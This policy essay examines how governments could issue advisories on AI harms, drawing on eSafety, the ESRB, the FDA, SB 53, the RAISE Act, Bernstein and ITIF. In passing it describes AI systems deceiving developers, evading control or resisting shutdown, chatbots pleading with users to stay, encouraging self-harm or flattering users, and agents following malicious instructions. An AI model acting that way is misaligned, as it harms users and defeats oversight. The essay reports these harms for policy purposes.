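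Australia shows the difference best, because the same regulator used both binding and non-binding tools on the same industry. On 16 October 2025, eight months after its advisory, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Their answers, which eSafety published in March 2026, showed that none of the four had a robust age check. They had relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age. Three didn't direct users to help when those users mentioned self-harm, and two had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. The advisory may have helped parents, but it had not persuaded these companies to take basic precautions.

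All four services then made changes or promised to. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and closed chat to under-18s there, as it was doing worldwide. Chai restricted free chat and asked users to pay for a subscription, Nomi promised to add more age checks, and Chub AI blocked Australians from its service.

The notices were probably not the only reason, since binding codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026. Pressure from US lawsuits also helps explain Character.AI's decision. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia is the strongest evidence that Australian regulation mattered, because a company worried about American courts would have no reason to leave Australia. eSafety considered the withdrawal a positive development. It keeps Australian children off the service unless they disguise their location, but it doesn't protect children in countries where Chub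 AI still operates.

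## Who could issue an AI advisory, and for which harms would it suit?

The warnings about smoking, vaping and social media concerned products that people choose to use and that mainly harm their users. Some AI harms fit this pattern, but others affect people who have never used a chatbot. An official considering an AI advisory therefore has to ask who could prevent the harm.

### What made cigarettes easy to warn about

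Five features of cigarettes made a warning useful. People agreed on what a cigarette was, so Congress could specify which packs needed a label. Researchers could measure exposure by asking people how many they smoked a day. The design changed slowly enough that studies of men who smoked in the 1950s still applied in 1964. Smokers suffered most of the harm, and they could avoid it by quitting, although nicotine made that hard.

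Vapes and social media have fewer of these features. The CDC's 2019 warning was too broad partly because "vaping" covered both legal nicotine devices and black-market cannabis cartridges. A teenager can leave social media, though doing so often harms their friendships. AI products fit the pattern even less well, to a degree that depends on the harm.

| | Defined product? | Measurable exposure? | Stable design? | Harm to the user? | Can the user avoid it? |
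|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes | Yes, cigarettes a day | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, with difficulty |
| Vapes | Partly | Roughly | No, brands keep changing | Yes | Yes, with difficulty |
| Social media | Mostly | Yes, hours a day | No | Mostly | Yes, at a social cost |
| Dependence on companion chatbots | Partly, since people also confide in ordinary assistants | Yes, but companies hold the records | No | Yes | Yes, but hardest for lonely people |
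| Wrong medical advice | Partly | Only if somebody checks the answers | No | Yes, or someone in their care | Often, by checking first |
| AI-enabled fraud and cyberattack | No | No | No | No, to the attacker's victims | Only by guarding against attackers |
| Loss of control over advanced systems | Partly | No | No | No, potentially to everybody | No |

### Where advice to users helps

Dependence on companion chatbots is the closest match to the older cases, because users can cut down and parents can step in. The main difficulty is evidence, since dependence develops over months of conversations that each look harmless, while a toxic message is visible in a single reply. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, give this as one reason AI safety researchers have neglected dependence. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found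 ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, only two of them about addiction. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but that can't fully explain so low a count. Chalkidis and Søgaard want public information campaigns as well as regulation, since companies gain nothing by encouraging people to use their products less.

An advisory on dependence should also warn about a behaviour, such as confiding in a chatbot instead of a person, rather than a type of app, because eSafety's survey suggests that most children who do this use ordinary assistants.

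Advice about AI's medical answers can help if it is specific. "Consult a doctor" is too general to change much, but an official could list the decisions where a wrong answer does the most damage, such as stopping a prescribed drug, working out a child's dose or waiting at home with chest pain. An advisory should address developers as well as patients, because a developer can correct a model's dosing error for every user at once, whereas advice helps only those who hear and remember it.

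Victims of AI-enabled fraud often aren't using AI themselves. Someone who gets a call in a cloned version of her grandson's voice needs advice about phone calls. In December 2024 the FBI suggested that families agree on a secret word to prove who is calling, and that people look for flaws in AI images, such as distorted hands. The advice about hands will become outdated as image generators improve, but the secret word should work however good cloned voices become. Officials who warn about fraud would do better to stick to advice that will still work as AI improves.

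Individuals can do less about cyberattacks. They can install updates, but a patient has to rely on the people who run her hospital's systems to protect her records. That is why the NCSC and the FBI wrote their recent alerts for organizations. Developers can also make their models harder to misuse, though they can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

Loss of control means that an AI system evades the people meant to direct it, for example by deceiving its developer or resisting shutdown. Users can't take precautions against that, and it might happen with a system that only the developer uses. A public advisory might still build support for a law, but any request to act would have to go to developers and governments. Financial regulators in Europe already have a way to send such requests.

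### Act or explain

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of national central banks have votes. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, the board can issue warnings, which identify a serious risk, and recommendations, which also set out what to do and by when. It sends them to governments, supervisors and EU institutions, not to banks.

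Neither warnings nor recommendations are binding, but a recommendation requires a reply. The authority that receives one must tell the board, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done and justify any inaction. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. When the recommendation is public, the Parliament can also invite the board's chair to explain the finding, and the authority can ask to take part. A warning doesn't require a reply, but according to the Czech National Bank's *ESRB Warnings and Recommendations*, the board monitors whether anyone has dealt with the risk and may follow up with a recommendation.

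The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned several countries in 2016 about housing risks such as household debt, and in June 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them that had not done enough. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) reports that six assessors graded the replies. No assessor graded their own country's authorities, and each country could respond to the draft findings.

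| Country | Grade in an earlier round | Final grade, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Sweden | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |
| Finland | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |

The earlier grades come from the ESRB's own summary. By the final round, the countries had acted on 13 of 18 separate requests. They took no action on four, and the assessors accepted the explanation for two of those. The assessors could not evaluate the remaining request because it depended on a legal change that the country had not made.

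That is a much better record than any advisory to AI companies has, but compliance doesn't necessarily lower the risk. House prices in most of the six countries kept rising until 2022, and in several of them the risk from household debt stayed the same or grew. For some of the requests, the assessors checked only whether a reform went in the right direction. The grades also don't account for what the countries would have done without a recommendation.

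The board's membership probably explains part of its success. Dierick, in an article on the ESRB and housing, attributes the very high rate of compliance to the board's composition, its option to publish and the duty to act or explain. Central bank governors sit on the board, and many of them lead authorities that receive its recommendations. An AI board could give developers seats for the same benefit, but the British bookmakers' slogan shows the risk of letting an industry help write its own warnings.

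Private companies can work under a similar rule. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or explain why they don't. In the US, a law that made AI developers publish explanations would face a compelled-speech challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A law requiring companies to tell a regulator whether a feature exists and when they will change it would be easier to defend than one requiring them to publish an opinion on whether their product harms children.

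Two other features of financial warning systems would suit AI. The ESRB can keep a warning confidential, which would matter if publishing a weakness in an advanced model helped people exploit it. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council can also issue an observation, a step below a warning, for risks that may be building up. It always publishes its observations, and they don't oblige anyone to act. An official could use a similar step to flag a suspected AI harm without issuing a warning.

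### Warnings built from reports of harm

The FDA's safety communications solve a different problem, which is learning about a harm early enough to warn people. Drug makers must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report any reaction voluntarily. Analysts then look for reactions that make up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. If 40 of 1,000 reports about a sleeping pill mention sleepwalking (4%), compared with 100 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs (0.1%), sleepwalking is 40 times as common in the pill's reports. Reviewers next read the individual cases, look for other explanations such as alcohol, and check published studies. If the link seems real, the FDA tells the public what it knows and what patients should do.

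In April 2019, for example, the FDA warned about Ambien and two similar sleeping pills. It had found 66 cases over 26 years in which people were seriously harmed after doing things like sleepwalking or driving while not fully awake, and 20 of them died. That was very few cases for such widely used drugs, but the injuries were severe and patients could avoid them by stopping the drug after a first episode. The announcement itself was not binding, but the FDA can also require changes to drug labels, and it used that power to put its most prominent type of warning on all three drugs.

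Reports of drug reactions can't show how common a reaction is, because most people never send one and publicity about a drug prompts more reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes some evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. The report, requested by Governor Newsom, recommends a similar system for AI, partly so that officials can warn users. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms so that serious reports don't get lost among trivial ones. The report also stresses that somebody has to read what is sent in. The federal government estimates that handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

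A reporting system for chatbots could let officials calculate how often a harm occurs, which the drug system can't, if companies shared how many people use their products and for how long. But a doctor who sees a patient with delusions after weeks of chatbot use has no obvious official form for reporting the case, because general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FDA's rules for medical software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies mostly on press reports, so it misses incidents that reporters don't hear about.

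### Could California's and New York's incident reports feed warnings?

California and New York have each passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sends the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and defines four kinds of incident:

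- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

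| Harm | Does SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|
| A teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot | No |
| Wrong medical advice that injures a patient | No |
| Fraud or a cyberattack by people who use AI | Rarely, because it must be enormous and the model must act largely without human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes, if somebody is hurt or the model deceives its developer in the way described |

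The suicides that led to the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI would therefore not have counted. Of the four harms, the law fits only loss of control well, and its clause on deception doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. That clause works like near-miss reporting in aviation, which officials would need to warn others in time.

But officials can't easily turn the reports into warnings. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the governor, legislators, state agencies and the federal government, but the act gives nobody the job of warning the public or other developers. Legislators gave the need to "alert policymakers and the public" as one reason for passing the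 act, but they provided for a yearly report of anonymized and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027. So few companies train such models that readers would learn very little from an anonymized total of one or two incidents.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law, with a shorter reporting deadline. It gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports from developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The department can pass reports to other agencies, including the attorney general, but its own yearly reports don't begin until 2028,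 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The two laws could still support an advisory system for loss of control if legislators added a power to warn other developers promptly, and confidentially where necessary. For companion chatbots, California's SB 243 is a better starting point than SB 53. It requires notices and makes operators report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A higher count would not necessarily mean that more users were in crisis, because a company that gets better at spotting them will report more referrals.

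### Which bodies could issue the warnings?

No single body has the data, expertise and public audience to warn about all four harms.

| Harm | Who could warn | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on companion chatbots | Surgeon General's office, with the FTC | A public audience, and the FTC's power to demand answers from companies | Regular reports of harm |
| Wrong medical advice | FDA | Experience with safety reports, and doctors' attention | Authority over chatbots that nobody markets as medical |
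| Fraud and cyberattack | FBI, FTC and cybersecurity agencies | Complaints from victims and technical detail about attacks | Any way to withdraw open models |
| Loss of control | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Staff who test advanced models | A duty on developers to answer |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published something close to an advisory. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that AI agents built on them were far more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Its warnings would carry more weight if it criticized American developers as openly, but it has relied on voluntary agreements with them for access to their models, which gives it a reason to keep its criticism private. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has less of this problem because its addressees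 must reply.

The FTC may get a larger role. In June 2026 the House passed a package of child safety bills that would direct it to publish educational material on using chatbots responsibly. The FTC already has the answers it required from seven companies about companion chatbots, so its advice could draw on evidence that the Surgeon General's office lacked in May 2026.

### Should regulators recall companion chatbots instead?

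Some critics think warnings are too weak. In *From Bans to Recalls*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues that regulators should treat companion chatbots like drugs, medical devices and cars. She describes three layers of harm. Many chatbots lack basic safeguards, so some have encouraged self-harm or had sexual conversations with minors. Many also use emotional pressure to keep people talking, as when a chatbot answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" Finally, time with a chatbot may replace the friendships through which children learn social skills. Most existing laws deal with missing safeguards, and reminders that the chatbot isn't human address only part of the emotional pressure.

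Bernstein would ideally require companies to prove that a companion chatbot is safe before they release it. Since many chatbots are already on the market, she puts recalls first. Companies usually start recalls themselves, in her view because a regulator could order one. The regulator would need compulsory reports of harm and of how long people spend with each chatbot, which companies already collect for their own purposes. A company could carry out a recall by changing or disabling the harmful feature remotely, as carmakers now do with some software faults.

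She then argues that the GUARD Act and other bills that legislators call bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer design. She answers two practical objections. If a company operates from abroad, Apple and Google could remove its app from their American stores. If children lie about their age, the company is still at fault unless its product keeps minors out by default.

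The comparison with recalls fails because a carmaker that fixes faulty brakes can sell the same car again, while under the bills she describes, a companion chatbot could return to minors only if it stopped simulating companionship, which is its purpose. That may be the right policy for children, but it is a ban on a type of product, and its supporters have to defend it as one. A recall system that tested individual products would be different, but no agency can order a recall of a companion chatbot. Congress would first have to create that power, which would be no quicker than passing a label law.

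The evidence on loneliness is also weaker than Bernstein suggests. She writes that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, citing a study by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot people used, not the hours they spent on it, so lonelier people may have used it more. She also reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 35 in 2024, but most of that fall happened before companion chatbots became popular. In another study she cites, 3% of the participants, all students who used the companion app Replika, said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their own accounts can't prove a benefit, but the authorities would need to check for one before taking the product away.

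The strongest part of her proposal is the recall power, which gives companies a reason to act on a warning. Officials could use an advisory to name the fault and ask companies to fix it, but it would not let them order a recall. FDA requests work because companies know what the agency can do next.

### The case against labels

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies, rejects both bans and labels. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that most users ignore warning labels, that children often don't understand them, and that people will click away chatbot notices without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. It adds that labels would let legislators show concern without protecting anybody.

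ITIF also rejects the comparison with tobacco, because all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals while chatbots differ, and no research shows that chatbots cause harm on a similar scale. Because a ban would cut children off from support available at any hour, ITIF prefers parental controls, lessons in using AI, procedures for users who mention suicide, and a setting on each device that tells apps the user is a child. It would also hold chatbots that act as professionals to professional standards. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed mental health professional.

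ITIF is right that nobody has shown that repeated notices change what chatbot users do. But a warning that most users ignore can still be worthwhile if it changes the behavior of a small minority, as with picture warnings on cigarettes. ITIF also makes an exception to its own rule when it asks chatbots to disclose that a company has paid for part of an answer, because users couldn't otherwise know. The same reason could justify other notices.

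The differences among chatbots are a good argument against one label for all of them, but also for testing each one and warning about the bad ones, as the FDA does with drugs. ITIF's claim that users prefer flattering chatbots, even when these give bad advice, is a poor defence of them, because people can prefer a product that is bad for them. The study ITIF relies on, published in *Science*, appears to be one that Bernstein also cites, and it concluded that flattery promotes dependence.

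An advisory avoids some of ITIF's objections because it takes nothing away from users, doesn't interrupt conversations and requires no age checks. ITIF also wants parents to do most of the protecting, and parents can only use controls well if someone tells them what to look for.

### An advisory on companion chatbots for minors

The advisory outlined below is invented, but it uses existing evidence and powers. The Surgeon General's office and the FTC would issue it together, so that a health authority speaks to families and an agency with company records supplies the facts.

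The office should publish once it can document a specific fault in several products. It could probably do so now, because court filings contain conversations in which chatbots discussed suicide with minors, and eSafety learned through legal notices that four services lacked basic safeguards. The advisory would concern the third of American teenagers who, according to surveys, have used AI for personal interactions such as friendship or emotional support. The FTC should use its orders to add figures on how long minors spend with each product.

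An advisory on companion chatbots could say: "Some companion chatbots have encouraged self-harm or held sexual conversations with minors. We do not know how often this happens. Young people who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but we do not know whether the chatbot is the cause." Each sentence matches the strength of its evidence. The wording is specific enough for a company to check against its own product, and for a plaintiff to use later as proof that the company had been warned.

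**Addressees and requests.** Each group gets only requests that it can carry out.

| Addressee | Request | Cost if the harm turns out to be small |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Ask which chatbots your child confides in; keep phones out of the bedroom at night; don't cut off a distressed child's chatbot abruptly | Low |
| Doctors and school counsellors | Ask about chatbots whenever you ask about sleep and friends | A minute per visit |
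| Named companies | Stop chatbots from pleading with minors who say goodbye; direct users who mention self-harm to help; publish the hours that under-18s spend | Low for users, some lost revenue |
| Congress | Fund a reporting system for harm from chatbots, and a trial of reminders | Money |

All of these pass the decision rule for warnings even if the harm is fairly unlikely, because a false alarm would do little harm. Advice to every teenager to stop using companion chatbots might not pass, so the advisory would leave it out. The request about abrupt withdrawal reflects the distress of Replika users whose chatbot suddenly changed.

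The office would ask each company to reply within 90 days, saying what it had changed or why it had changed nothing, and would publish the replies side by side. A company could refuse unless a statute required it to reply. The office should state in the advisory that refusing carries no penalty, because the FTC has enforcement powers and a request that hinted at punishment could look like coercion.

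Six months after publication, the office would test the products again and correct the advisory. The advisory would lapse after a year unless the office renewed it, because chatbots change too quickly for a warning to stay accurate for longer. An expiry date also gives a new administration a reason to examine the evidence before keeping or dropping the warning.

To measure the advisory's success, the FTC would use test accounts registered to 15-year-olds to record how each product responds to a goodbye and to a mention of self-harm, once before publication and again six months later. The tests would show whether products had changed, but other pressures could explain a change. Washington's ban on manipulative engagement features takes effect in January 2027, so a company might stop its product from pleading with users to stay because of that law. Whether companies publish the hours that under-18s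 spend on their products is a better test of the advisory's influence, since no American law appears to require it.

The office could test how the guidance affects doctors by sending it to a randomly chosen half of paediatric practices first and to the rest six months later. This would provide a comparison group, which national warnings usually lack. The office could compare how often doctors in each half asked about chatbots and how many children they referred for help. Researchers should also survey the patients about loneliness and distress, in case the questions led parents to take away a chatbot that a child relied on. If neither the products nor the doctors' habits have changed after a year, the office should publish that result and let the advisory lapse.
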